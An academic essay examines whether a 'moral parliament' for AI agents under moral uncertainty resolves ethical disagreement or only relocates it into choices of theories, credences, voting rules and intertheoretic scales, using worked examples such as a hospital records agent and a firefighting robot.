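# Whether a moral parliament for uncertain AI agents relocates ethical disagreement or resolves it

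## What a moral parliament is and what the relocation charge says

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when one does not know which moral theory is correct. The decision-maker imagines an assembly in which each moral theory she finds plausible has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote over the options, and she acts on the result. Philosophers developed the idea for individual people. Some researchers now propose it for AI agents, systems that act on people's behalf with little supervision, because the people such a system affects disagree about ethics and its developers have no agreed theory to build in.

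Somebody has to decide which theories get seats, how the delegates vote and what happens if they reach no deal. The worry is that people who disagree about ethics may disagree about those decisions too, and for the same reasons.

### One decision under two rules

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims are true, and it can persist even when all the other facts are known. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020), the standard book on the subject, gives the example of Alice, who has £20. She can eat out, or she can pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

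Philosophers reason about such cases using two quantities, credence and choiceworthiness. A credence is a degree of confidence in a theory, from 0 to 1, and the credences across all the theories under consideration add up to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) writes it as a number *t*(*a*) that theory *t* assigns to action *a*, though some theories rank options without assigning numbers. An aggregation rule is any method that turns theories, credences and verdicts into one decision.

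Suppose an AI agent manages a hospital's patient records, and a research group asks for them. The agent can release the records without asking the patients (A) or refuse (B). Its developers have given it a credence of 0.55 in a welfare theory and 0.45 in a rights theory. On the welfare theory, only total benefit matters, and release does slightly more good than refusal. On the rights theory, release is a grave betrayal of the patients. Let refusal have a value of 0 on both theories.

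| | Welfare theory (0.55) | Rights theory (0.45) | Credence-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: release the records | +2 | −40 | −16.9 |
| B: refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under My Favourite Theory, an agent does what the theory with the highest credence recommends. This rule selects A, and would do so even if the rights theory scored A at −40,000 instead of −40. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds the products, and picks the option with the highest total. A's total is (0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −40) = 1.1 − 18 = −16.9. Refusal scores 0, so MEC selects B.

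Many people intuitively agree with MEC here. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, with credences of 51% and 49%, and think it reckless to follow the slightly more likely theory when the act is gravely wrong according to the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use the same percentages in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* but are more guarded, writing that My Favourite Theory's insensitivity to the stakes "appears troubling" in some examples.

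But MEC's answer depends on +2 and −40 being amounts of the same thing. If *g* is the gain from A on the welfare theory and *l* is the loss from A on the rights theory, MEC picks A only if 0.55*g* is greater than 0.45*l*, so the loss must be less than about 1.22 times the gain. In the table, the loss is twenty times the gain because the table puts both theories on one scale. Neither theory fixes how a unit of welfare compares with a unit of betrayal. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, contrast this with ordinary risk, where a gambler can count every outcome in dollars and a football coach can count every play in net points. MacAskill and colleagues accept that plain MEC needs such comparisons between theories. They argue that the comparisons often make sense and offer substitutes for cases where they don't.

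### Where the parliament came from

Nick Bostrom suggested the parliament in 2006 and developed it with his colleague Toby Ord. The first public version was a blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), which begins from the difficulty just described. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. Creating a happy person who is less happy than the people already alive might, for example, add 5 units to the total and take 2 units off the average. Bostrom asks what one should do for different ways of dividing one's confidence between the two theories. Standard decision theory has no ready answer, even though the theories are closely related and both rank outcomes by happiness.

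Bostrom offered the parliament as a metaphor and called it "a bit under-determined". The post illustrates it with someone who has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. The egoist delegates would get their way on most things. The utilitarian delegates would trade their influence over everyday matters for concessions where they think the most is at stake. The person might therefore donate part of their income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and live selfishly otherwise.

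Newberry and Ord published the first formal statement twelve years later, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They stress that a theory's power in the parliament depends only on its credence. Its delegates decide where to use that power. The hope was that this would let the decision reflect how much each theory has at stake without requiring anyone to compare stakes across theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that these two aims seem to conflict.

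Bargaining avoids this problem because each delegate compares issues only within her own theory. In the hospital example, the parliament might also have to decide whether to fund a large screening programme, which matters far more than the records on the welfare theory but hardly at all on the rights theory. The rights delegates can then promise to vote for the programme if the welfare delegates vote against releasing the records. Each group gets a better result by the standards of its own theory, and nobody has to say how much welfare would justify a betrayal.

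The same feature is supposed to block fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence controls a decision because it assigns enormous stakes to it. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Under MEC, such a theory could dominate a person's choices even though she hardly believes it. In a parliament, it gets only a few delegates, and it can't gain more by assigning high stakes to every issue. Kaczmarek and colleagues likewise count it as an advantage of their own bargaining method that it doesn't require comparisons between theories.

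If the screening programme is taken off the agenda again, the rights delegates have nothing to trade. A simple vote of the hundred delegates on the records then goes 55 to 45 for release, the option My Favourite Theory chose. So the parliament is sensitive to stakes only when there is other business to trade over, a compromise option, or a voting rule that gives the majority a reason to deal. Newberry and Ord favour such a rule, proportional chances voting, under which delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. They claim only that the parliament is "somewhat sensitive" to stakes.

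Their main worked example does contain a compromise. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Of her hundred delegates, 40 represent a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30 a theory that adds vertebrates, 10 a theory that adds all animals, and 20 a flat prohibition on eating pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she should order the pie. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it, while 60 strongly object to the pie and 10 to the clams. They concede that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict. Their prediction rests on a reasonable guess about how the negotiations would go, and calculation could not refute a different guess about how much the human-welfare delegates want the pie.

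### A neutral procedure that nobody has fully specified

Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a "value-neutral crucible" in which compromise and consensus might emerge. They later grant that a complete and acceptable specification "may be roughly equivalent to solving the problem of ideal governance". Political theorists have not agreed on the best parliament for a country, so there is no finished design to borrow. In their conclusion, Newberry and Ord call this a charge of "inherited insolubility", which they regard as a challenge to overcome rather than a "knock-out blow".

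They also present the parliament as a family of methods that includes both rival rules. My Favourite Theory corresponds to a parliament in which the largest party holds absolute power. MEC corresponds to one in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins, with no deals or strategic voting. In the hospital case, the same hundred delegates, 55 for the welfare theory and 45 for the rights theory, release the records under one constitution and refuse under the other. The credences determine how many seats each theory gets, but the decision in this case also depends on the constitution.

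Calling a parliament "neutral" can therefore mean that no theory gets extra seats because of what it recommends, which a parliament can plausibly satisfy. It can also mean, more ambitiously, that the rules of procedure don't favour any theory either. Newberry and Ord give no argument for this second claim, and their own comparison with political theory counts against it.

### The relocation charge

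The charge that such procedures only move a moral dispute somewhere else comes from Baum and Slavkovik's (2025) *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, which examines a common strategy among AI developers. Developers collect preferences or judgements from many people and build a system that reflects the pooled result, instead of settling what is right. A familiar version is training on human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Baum and Slavkovik call this pooling social aggregation and distinguish it from moral aggregation, the weighing of duties, rights, consequences and other considerations against one another. They argue that social aggregation "cannot replace moral aggregation but merely relocates it", often opaquely. Developers still have to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent and weigh what the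 stakeholders say, and which procedure to use. Each decision shapes the outcome and needs a moral justification.

Seth Baum (not the Kevin Baum of the later paper) had already argued much of this in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns her values from her driving will speed, while one that learns them from a questionnaire will save energy. Both methods are easy to build and have some claim to capture what she really values, so the engineer who picks one is choosing between speed and the environment. Designers cannot leave such questions to the process itself either. An electorate can vote on who gets to vote, but somebody has to choose that electorate first. In the United States and elsewhere, it was men who first voted to enfranchise women.

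A critic needs a further argument to apply the charge to a parliament of theories. Baum and Slavkovik separately classify methods that combine several moral theories' evaluations, according to how probable each theory is, as uncertainty aggregation. Their formula for it is MEC with factual uncertainty added. A parliament whose seats reflect one person's confidence in each theory belongs in or near that category. It doesn't combine different people's preferences, and it has no electorate whose membership could be disputed.

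The seats may also represent people. Szabo and Modgil treat credences as a proxy for the proportions of a group that favour each theory, so a population split evenly between consequentialists and believers in strict duties gives each side 0.5. They note that the numbers can instead express one individual's confidence. If the numbers describe a population, the parliament aggregates people's views and the relocation charge applies directly, because somebody had to decide whose opinions went into the hospital agent's 55% and how to tell from what those people said whether they held a welfare theory.

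If the seats express one person's confidence, the critic must instead argue that the parliament's own settings are moral choices that the credences leave open. Newberry and Ord's concession about ideal governance supports the claim that the credences leave the settings open. Seth Baum gives some support for the claim that the settings are moral choices. He observes that developers who build a fixed ethical theory into a machine face similar questions to those who poll the public, such as whether future generations count, or whether the AI itself does. This shows that designers must choose, but not that a person's choice of voting rule, say, will correspond to her views on welfare and rights. To establish that, the critic has to look at the settings individually.

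The two readings are hard to separate in practice for an AI agent. MacAskill and colleagues argue that when equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree about a moral question, each should become less sure of her own answer. A developer who accepts this will look at how opinion divides before giving the agent its credences. But a view that 45% of people hold might deserve a credence of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on the arguments for it, and a developer who sets the credence at exactly 0.45 has decided whose judgement to trust.

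Baum and Slavkovik draw a mild conclusion. They want the assumptions behind social aggregation stated openly so that others can contest and revise them, but they don't want developers to abandon it. The contentious word in their thesis is "merely". It is hard to deny that designers of any such procedure face moral choices, but the paper doesn't try to measure whether the procedure leaves as much disagreement as there was at the start.

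### Resolved, relocated or narrowed

A parliament sometimes resolves a dispute about what to do, even though the moral disagreement behind it remains. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare most likely has no moral value, but she isn't certain. The risotto is better if animals matter and no worse if they don't. The foie gras is therefore Pareto-dominated, meaning that some alternative is better on at least one theory and at least as good on all the others. Any parliament that never selects dominated options will choose the risotto, however its seats are divided among the theories. People who disagree about whether animals matter can all accept that choice.

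The hospital with only two options is different, because there MEC moves the disagreement without changing it. Suppose two developers, one convinced of the welfare theory and the other of the rights theory, agree to use MEC and must set the exchange rate between the theories' numbers. With the figures in the table, the decision flips when one unit on the rights theory counts for about a sixteenth of a unit on the welfare theory. Below that rate the agent releases the records, and above it the agent refuses. Once both developers know this, an argument about the rate is an argument about releasing the records, with the same people on the same sides. The rate may not even be much of a new subject, since an exchange rate between welfare and rights is very nearly a weight. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (2024) points out that people who agree on which moral considerations matter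 often still disagree about their weights.

A third option, C, is to ask the patients and release only the records of those who consent. If the welfare theory gives C +1.8, slightly less than full release, and the rights theory gives it −1, for the nuisance and the pressure on patients, MEC now selects C, with a total of 0.99 − 0.45 = 0.54. It selects C at any exchange rate between about 0.006 and 2.2, the highest rate being some 350 times the lowest. The developers can still disagree about the rate, and at the extremes their disagreement would affect what the agent does, but over most of the range they could plausibly defend, it would not. The parliament's procedure has narrowed their dispute without ending it, mostly because of the new option. A procedure that gives delegates a reason to look for such options narrows disputes more than one that doesn't.

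Two questions sort these cases. The first is whether changing the setting, within the range that reasonable people would defend, changes the decision. If it doesn't, disagreement about the setting is harmless in that case. If it does, the second question is whether people's preferred settings follow from their first-order views, which are their views about what is right or good, not about how to decide when such views conflict. If they do, the disagreement about the setting repeats the original moral dispute. If they don't, people still disagree, but about something different, and welfare theorists and rights theorists can be on the same side.

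A preferred setting can follow from a moral view in two ways. First, people can reason backwards from the result they want, as the developers did with their exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues reject a related kind of reasoning, which argues from first-order moral claims to a conclusion about which aggregation rule is correct. They think this is generally illegitimate because the credences already take those claims into account. That seems right for one person thinking alone, but it is less convincing for two people who have different credences and each expect the other to cheat a little. The second way is more respectable and harder to rule out. A moral theory may itself have implications about procedure, so that an honest believer has reason to prefer one setting whatever result it gives.

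The choice of MEC as the rule is partly a dispute about method and partly a moral one. One argument for MEC does not depend on any particular moral theory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is sure that she must not eat a person but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be odd if what she should do depended on which it was, so moral and factual uncertainty should get the same treatment, and the standard treatment for factual uncertainty is to maximise an expected value. A believer in welfare and a believer in rights could both accept that argument, or both reject it, as Kaczmarek and colleagues are inclined to, on the ground that moral theories lack the common scale that factual gambles usually have. That dispute is about method, and people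 with the same moral theory could take either side. But Bostrom noted in 2009 that many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected utility. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it "a little awkward" that MEC and their own bargaining method both assume theories that handle factual risk in the expected-utility way, which leaves out any theory that judges a risky act by its worst possible outcome. Someone who holds such a theory has a moral reason to object to the averaging even before seats are assigned.

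## Deciding which theories sit and how many delegates each gets

Most writing on moral parliaments assumes that the theories and their shares of delegates are already settled. Newberry and Ord take the credences as given, so that the parliament "manifests mid-session" whenever a decision comes up. MacAskill and colleagues leave open how much credence each theory deserves. Anyone who builds a parliament into an AI agent has to list the theories and then assign a credence to each.

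### Which theories get in

In principle, the list of theories could be endless. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2017) has some sympathy for regularity, the principle that every claim logic alone doesn't settle deserves a credence above 0 and below 1, even the claim that torturing babies for fun is obligatory. Tarsney adds that a credence can be too close to zero to be worth including in one's deliberations. In a parliament of a hundred delegates, such a theory's share would round down to zero.

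People will complain if a designer excludes a theory they hold. Leaving such a theory out has the same effect as giving it a credence of 0, and a designer who does so deliberately has already judged it false or almost certainly false.

Which theories get seats can matter even when the number of seats each one gets seemed not to. Jane's choice between foie gras and risotto looked safe because the risotto was better if animals matter and no worse if they don't. That may no longer hold if the meat is lamb and total utilitarianism has a seat. MacAskill and colleagues point out that buying lamb leads farmers to raise fairly happy sheep that would otherwise never have lived, so on some mainstream consequentialist views it may be wrong *not* to buy it. If so, the risotto is worse on one of the theories, and Jane needs to know how many seats that theory has. She could make the risotto the safe choice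 again by refusing total utilitarianism a seat, but she would then be taking a side in population ethics.

### One theory or ten

Once a theory is admitted to the parliament, the designer has to decide whether to count it as one theory or several. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, the view that one ought to pursue one's own good. She divides the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, at 9% each. Under My Favourite Theory, she must act on the theory she has the most credence in, which is now egoism. The rule can therefore require an act she is 90% sure is wrong, even when she is 90% sure that another is permissible. If she had counted utilitarianism as a single theory, she would have had to follow utilitarianism instead.

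Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of My Favourite Theory, proposed counting two theories as one only if the decision-maker is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this produces far too many theories. Their example is Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she gives 1% credence to each of 98 versions and the remaining 2% to utilitarianism. The versions all recommend the same option in the choice she faces and differ only in rare cases. Under My Favourite Theory, she should still follow utilitarianism.

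Other rules avoid the problem by adding up the versions. My Favourite Option picks the option most likely to be permissible, and the ten utilitarian versions together contribute 90% to the probability for any act they all permit. If the ten versions all score an act at *v*, MEC adds 0.09*v* ten times and gets 0.9*v*, the same as for a single theory with 90% credence. In a parliament that decides by a simple vote, ten groups of nine delegates cast the same ninety votes as one group of ninety. The problem returns only if the constitution gives power to the largest party.

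Voting theorists have a related requirement called independence of clones, under which adding a near-copy of an existing candidate shouldn't change the result of an election. My Favourite Theory violates the analogous requirement for theories because it treats them as candidates, and similar candidates split the vote. Most other rules treat theories as voters, and dividing one voter's weight among identical voters doesn't change the result.

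Options can have clones too. Under each theory, the Borda rule scores an option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, then weights these scores by credence. MacAskill and colleagues apply it to a runaway train that will kill five people unless Sophie acts. She can do nothing, flip a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian theories. Flipping the switch wins with 50 points against 40 for doing nothing. If the switch can go left or right with the same result, doing nothing rises to 60 and wins, while each way of flipping stays at 50. MacAskill and colleagues fix this by giving every option a size, which is divided up when the option is split. Flipping then wins however many ways there are to do it. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, doubts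 that anyone can define such sizes in a principled and general way without absurd practical results.

Adding up versions protects a parliament only if the designer divides a fixed credence among them. A designer with no firm opinions may instead list the theories that come to mind and weight them equally. In the hospital case, a list with two welfare theories and one rights theory gives welfare two thirds of the delegates, and a simple vote releases the records. If the list has one welfare theory and two rights theories, the records stay private. The designer could divide credence first among families of theories and then among versions, but the families have disputed members. Szabo and Modgil discuss two-level utilitarianism, on which an agent normally follows moral rules and calculates consequences only when the rules run out. They call it a kind of synthesis of utilitarianism and deontology,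 the family of theories built on duties and prohibitions, so a designer could put it in either family.

### Whose confidence sets the weights

The simplest source of weights is the designer's own beliefs. Using them keeps the parliament close to its original purpose of guiding one unsure person. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the relevant credences are those a person has or those her evidence supports. The difference matters a lot for an agent that acts on other people's behalf. If the standard is what the designer's evidence supports, a critic can say she built the agent wrongly, and the two must then argue about which moral theories are plausible.

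A designer who distrusts her own judgement may turn to experts, for example through surveys of professional philosophers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes two. The first questioned 931 philosophers from 99 departments in 2009. The second, from 2020, asked respondents to choose among deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, a division into families that has all the difficulties just described. In a passage quoted on the website Thomistica, Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that the first survey's target group had a "strong (although not exclusive) bias toward analytic or Anglocentric philosophy". Someone who learned ethics from Aquinas or Confucius could fairly object to taking an AI agent's weights from that group. The designer also cannot pick out the reliable experts by their record because, as Tarsney observes, nobody can check how often a person's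 moral judgements are correct.

Using expert surveys to allocate delegates is also technically difficult, because the results may show how many people favour a view but not how confident they are. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 report that 69% of respondents accept or lean towards cognitivism, the view that moral judgements can be true or false, and 21% accept or lean towards the view that they can't. These figures group respondents who are certain with those who are wavering. Suppose a hundred philosophers each have 0.6 credence in deontology and 0.4 in consequentialism. A survey of this type would find that all hundred lean towards deontology, and a designer who copied the result would give consequentialism no delegates, whereas allocating by average credence would give it 40% of the delegates. A designer who relies on experts therefore needs to ask how confident they are in each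 theory.

The third source is the public. In Szabo and Modgil's evenly split population, deontology and consequentialism get 0.5 each, the same weights they would get from a person who is evenly undecided. But a credence of 0.5 in deontology means that it is as likely to be true as not, while a population share of 0.5 means that half the people support it. If the designer alone has read a strong argument against deontology, her credence should fall, but the share stays the same. A change in the birth rate among deontologists would change the share without giving her a reason to change her credence.

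Past moral opinion shows how much an accurate representation of people's views can differ from a good estimate of what is right. Tarsney lists slavery and the abandonment of infants among practices that many societies generally accepted. In a slave-owning society, a parliament weighted by opinion would have had a large bloc of delegates for slavery. It would have accurately represented the people whom a pollster there would have asked, but it would have been a terrible estimate of what is right.

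People will object to these sources on different grounds. A philosopher who is nearly certain of deontology will say that population weights understate how likely her theory is to be true. A convinced consequentialist will say the same about his own theory, so this dispute closely follows the first-order disagreement between them. A patient whose records the hospital agent holds may object instead that the designer has no business deciding for everyone using private credences, even reasonable ones. This is still a moral objection, about authority and fair treatment, but it divides people differently, since patients who believe in welfare can raise it as easily as patients who believe in rights. Replacing the designer's credences with population shares answers the patient's objection but not the philosopher's.

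### Weights that change with the situation

All of this assumes that a theory keeps the same weight from one decision to the next. Szabo and Modgil argue that it shouldn't. They imagine FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room holds insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts, and another holds an unconscious patient. FROBO can save either the insulin or the patient, but not both. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but depends on a forecast about the blockade that the robot lacks the time and computing power to make well. Its deontological rule is to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which it can apply without a forecast.

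They therefore let the weights differ from option to option. Utilitarianism starts at 0.6 and deontology at 0.4. For the left room, utilitarianism gets a reliability factor of 0.1 and deontology a factor of 1. Multiplying each starting weight by its factor gives 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87 so that they sum to 1. For the right room both factors are 1, so the weights don't change. An alternative formula, which takes the smaller of the factor and the starting weight, gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room after rescaling.

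In the first worked decision, the adjustment makes no difference. Utilitarianism scores the left room (the insulin) at 1 and the right room (the patient) at 0, while deontology scores them at 0 and 3. With the alternative formula, the totals are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the left room and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient. With unadjusted weights, the left room would have scored 0.6, and the robot would still have saved the patient. If deontology had scored the rescue at 1 instead of 3, the adjustment could have changed the outcome. The unadjusted totals would favour the insulin by 0.6 to 0.4, but under the multiplying formula the robot would switch to the patient once the reliability factor fell below about 0.44, so whoever set that factor would determine which room the robot chose.

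Szabo and Modgil's main result is that weights of this type can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one option above another if every theory does. In their example, act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism both prefer the left room. The robot now has so little computing power that only two-level utilitarianism's evaluation of the right room is reliable, because that evaluation rests on a rule about saving lives.

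| | Left room: weight | Left room: score | Right room: weight | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

MEC sends the robot to the right room, although both theories score the left room higher. Szabo and Modgil consider this acceptable and compare it with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within subgroups reverses in the total. They give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which once admitted men at a higher rate than women overall. Women had the higher rate in most of the largest departments, but they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Two-level utilitarianism is like a department with a high admission rate, because it scores both rooms highly, and it has most of the weight when the robot evaluates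 the right room.

The arithmetic is alike, but the Berkeley case is usually a warning against trusting the total, which would mean the robot should go left. The reversal also depends on something that normally makes no difference in MEC. Many theories fix only how the gaps between options compare, so subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores would leave its moral content unchanged. With a single set of weights, that would lower both totals equally. Here the scores change from 4 and 3 to 1 and 0, the totals also become 1 and 0, and the violation disappears. A result that depends on an arbitrary zero point is a poor reason to give up the principle. By going right, the robot also picks a Pareto-dominated option, which Jane avoided doing by choosing the risotto.

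Lowering utilitarianism's weight when prediction is poor is only partly neutral. A utilitarian can agree that an unreliable calculation is weak evidence of what utilitarianism recommends. But utilitarians already account for doubtful forecasts by multiplying by the probability. Suppose the insulin would save thirty people if the blockade lasts, and the chance of that is only 10%. The expected number saved is three, still more than the one patient next door. Cutting the theory's weight as well counts the same ignorance against it twice, and the rescaling gives the lost weight to deontology. A utilitarian who doubted the robot's calculations might want to give that weight to a simpler utilitarian rule of thumb, and would object on moral grounds to giving it to a rival theory.

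The adjustments don't always favour deontology. Szabo and Modgil also argue that rules deserve less weight in unforeseen situations, as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance. They don't claim that agents ought to use either of their formulas. A designer can therefore plausibly think that circumstances should affect the weights, but has no morally neutral way to decide by how much.

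### Theories that don't fit the format

Some theories are hard to include even once they have a seat and a weight, because they don't evaluate options in the form that the aggregation rule needs. Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity. MacAskill and colleagues think that Kant's ethics probably only ranks options. On this view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but there is no fact about which gap is larger. Tarsney gives an example with even less structure, an extreme libertarianism that forbids violating certain constraints and treats everything else as equally acceptable. Other theories have too much structure for a single number. One might compare options by how seriously they violate rights and use welfare only to break ties, so that no amount of welfare makes up for a worse violation. Ordinary morality seems to mix several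 of these forms.

A designer could admit only theories that supply suitable numbers. Tarsney finds little support for the view that rational people must do this, since philosophers have long disputed the axioms that would require it. This restriction would also exclude much of deontology on a technicality. Szabo and Modgil concede that numbers and rankings can't properly represent deontological theories, although their robot relies on a score of 3 from one such theory.

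The designer could instead supply the missing numbers, such as by using Borda scores for theories that only rank. Tarsney objects that this makes up information, since infinitely many sets of numbers fit any ranking. Or the designer could discard the numbers that other theories provide and keep only the rankings, but that can go badly over a series of decisions. For example, an agent might find three theories equally credible and face three choices. In each choice, two theories value one option at 1 and the third values the other option at 10, with a different theory in the minority each time. Always following the majority gives a total of 2 on every theory's scale, whereas always following the minority would give 10.

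Tarsney tentatively prefers to combine similar theories first. Betty can stop a runaway truck from killing five people only by destroying it, along with its innocent driver and a load of priceless art. She has 0.3 credence in a theory that counts only pleasure and pain, which scores destroying the truck at −30 and doing nothing at −100. She has another 0.3 in a theory that also values art for its own sake, which scores them at −230 and −100. She also has 0.25 credence in a deontological theory that favours destroying the truck and 0.15 in one that opposes it. These two theories only permit or forbid actions and don't score them. Adding up the credences gives 0.55 for destroying the truck. Tarsney's procedure first applies MEC to the two theories with scores, which gives −78 for destroying the truck and −60 for doing nothing. Their combined credence of 0.6 therefore counts against destroying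 it, and adding the second deontological theory brings the total against to 0.75.

So the decision reverses even though the credences stay the same. The two consequentialist theories also vote as a bloc with more than half the weight, so the deontological theories can never change the result of a choice between two options, even when the consequentialist theories disagree with each other. The result again depends on how the theories are counted and grouped. A deontologist who objects to being permanently outvoted, or a consequentialist who objects to having her numbers discarded, is defending the form of her own moral theory.

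Some philosophers would refuse a seat in the parliament. They hold that a person should act on the true moral theory even if her evidence points to another, so her credences have no bearing on what she ought to do. Giving this view more delegates would therefore not accommodate it. Tarsney thinks there are decisive objections to the view.

### Arguing about weights

A defender of the parliament can accept much of this and still think that it improves the discussion. People who disagree about a credence can move part of the way toward each other, which they can't do when the question is whether to release the records. A welfare theorist who hears a good argument for rights may lower her credence in her own theory from 0.9 to 0.8 without conceding that she was wrong. MacAskill and colleagues call anything that ought to change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim "moral information",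 whether it is an argument, an experience or an intuition, and they think it can be worth spending time and money to get.

Often she doesn't need to change her credence at all. Given the scores in the hospital case, if asking the patients for consent is an option, MEC selects it at any credence in the welfare theory from about 0.36 to 0.99. Two developers with credences of 0.4 and 0.9 disagree sharply about ethics, but both would build an agent that asks for consent.

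Other decisions depend more on the exact credence a theory gets. MacAskill and colleagues consider Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the global poor, at a time when $3,200 could save a child's life. Most people would think it wrong to refuse to spend that sum to remove a one-in-ten chance that a child drowns. MacAskill and colleagues infer that wrongly keeping the money is at least ten times as bad as wrongly giving it away, so anyone with a credence of 0.1 or more in Singer's conclusion should give. The intuition is less certain when the chance is one in a hundred, and they suggest that someone with a credence below 0.01 may keep the money. The answer is unclear between those two figures, and they say that settling how much credence Singer's conclusion deserves requires first-order moral philosophy.

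That is also where the reply is weakest, because centuries of debate have not brought philosophers to a consensus. Tarsney notes that the number of theories with active defenders is still growing and that ethics has no agreed method. People are also generally overconfident. When psychologists ask for a range that is 90% certain to contain the right answer, the ranges miss far more than a tenth of the time. A convinced deontologist will probably start with a credence of 0.95 in her theory and end close to it. Expressing her conviction as a number makes it easier to see when it affects the decision, but gives her no new reason to change her mind.

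## Putting the theories' verdicts on a common scale

Credences determine how many delegates each theory gets, but not how to combine their evaluations of the options. MEC adds up the delegates' scores, so the scores must be in the same unit. In the hospital example, the agent's decision depended on how a unit of betrayal compared with a unit of welfare. Philosophers have proposed several ways to set such an exchange rate, but they disagree about whether there is a correct one.

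### Why the scores have no shared unit

A theory's scores represent how it ranks options, including risky ones. Suppose a theory ranks A above C and counts getting B for certain as exactly as good as a coin toss between them. B then lies halfway between A and C, so one can score A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0. The scores 200, 100 and 0 would represent the same ranking, as would 207, 107 and 7. MacAskill and colleagues explain that if the scores *u* represent a theory, so do the scores *ku* + *c*, for any positive *k* and any *c*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures on different scales.

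The choice of *k* and *c* is harmless when there is only one theory. With two theories, whose credences are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the MEC total for an option *a* is

*p*₁*k*₁*u*₁(*a*) + *p*₂*k*₂*u*₂(*a*).

The constants *c* drop out because they add the same amount to every option, but the multipliers stay. Each multiplier appears only as a product with its theory's credence, so scaling either one has the same effect. If two theories have equal multipliers and credences of one third and two thirds, doubling the first theory's multiplier gives them equal weight. A poorly chosen multiplier could therefore undo a designer's work in getting the credences right.

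In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only cultivating virtue does. Neither theory contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because each counts one of them as worthless. Averaging their scores would be like averaging inches with degrees Celsius.

Even when two theories agree about a case, their agreement may not fix an exchange rate between their units of value. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a drug that would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Utilitarians and prioritarians both think that saving the two women is twice as good as saving one, so one might treat saving one as equally valuable on both theories. Suppose that prioritarians value a life at the square root of its length. If the women are 16, saving one is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian and 9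 to a utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If they are 64, saving one is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to a prioritarian and still 9 to a utilitarian, so the same method gives a different rate of about 16.5 utilitarian units.

### Theories that do compare

MacAskill and colleagues nonetheless think that many theories are comparable. One version of utilitarianism might count only humans, and another might count all sentient creatures but otherwise agree with the first. It is natural to assume that a human life has the same value on both. If so, a world with a hundred humans scores 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals, each worth half a human, raises the all-species score to 500 and leaves the humans-only score at 100, so more is at stake on the all-species theory.

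Sepielli makes a similar point in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* about a student who learns how factory farms work and begins to suspect that they are as bad as cruelty to people. The student now thinks that factory farming might be terrible, not that cruelty to people might be fairly minor. Sepielli concludes that the comparison is already part of the theories the student has in mind.

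MacAskill and colleagues go further and argue that two theories can agree on every ranking, including rankings of gambles, and still differ in how much is at stake. For example, someone who values her family above strangers might come to value everyone equally, either because she decides that family ties add no value or because she decides that she has such a tie to everybody. She ranks options as a utilitarian would in both cases, but a stranger's death is worse on the second view. To explain this, they compare choiceworthiness to mass. Some metaphysicians think that objects have definite masses in themselves, so everything in the universe could have been twice as massive with all the ratios unchanged. If options likewise have definite amounts of choiceworthiness, all theories share one absolute scale.

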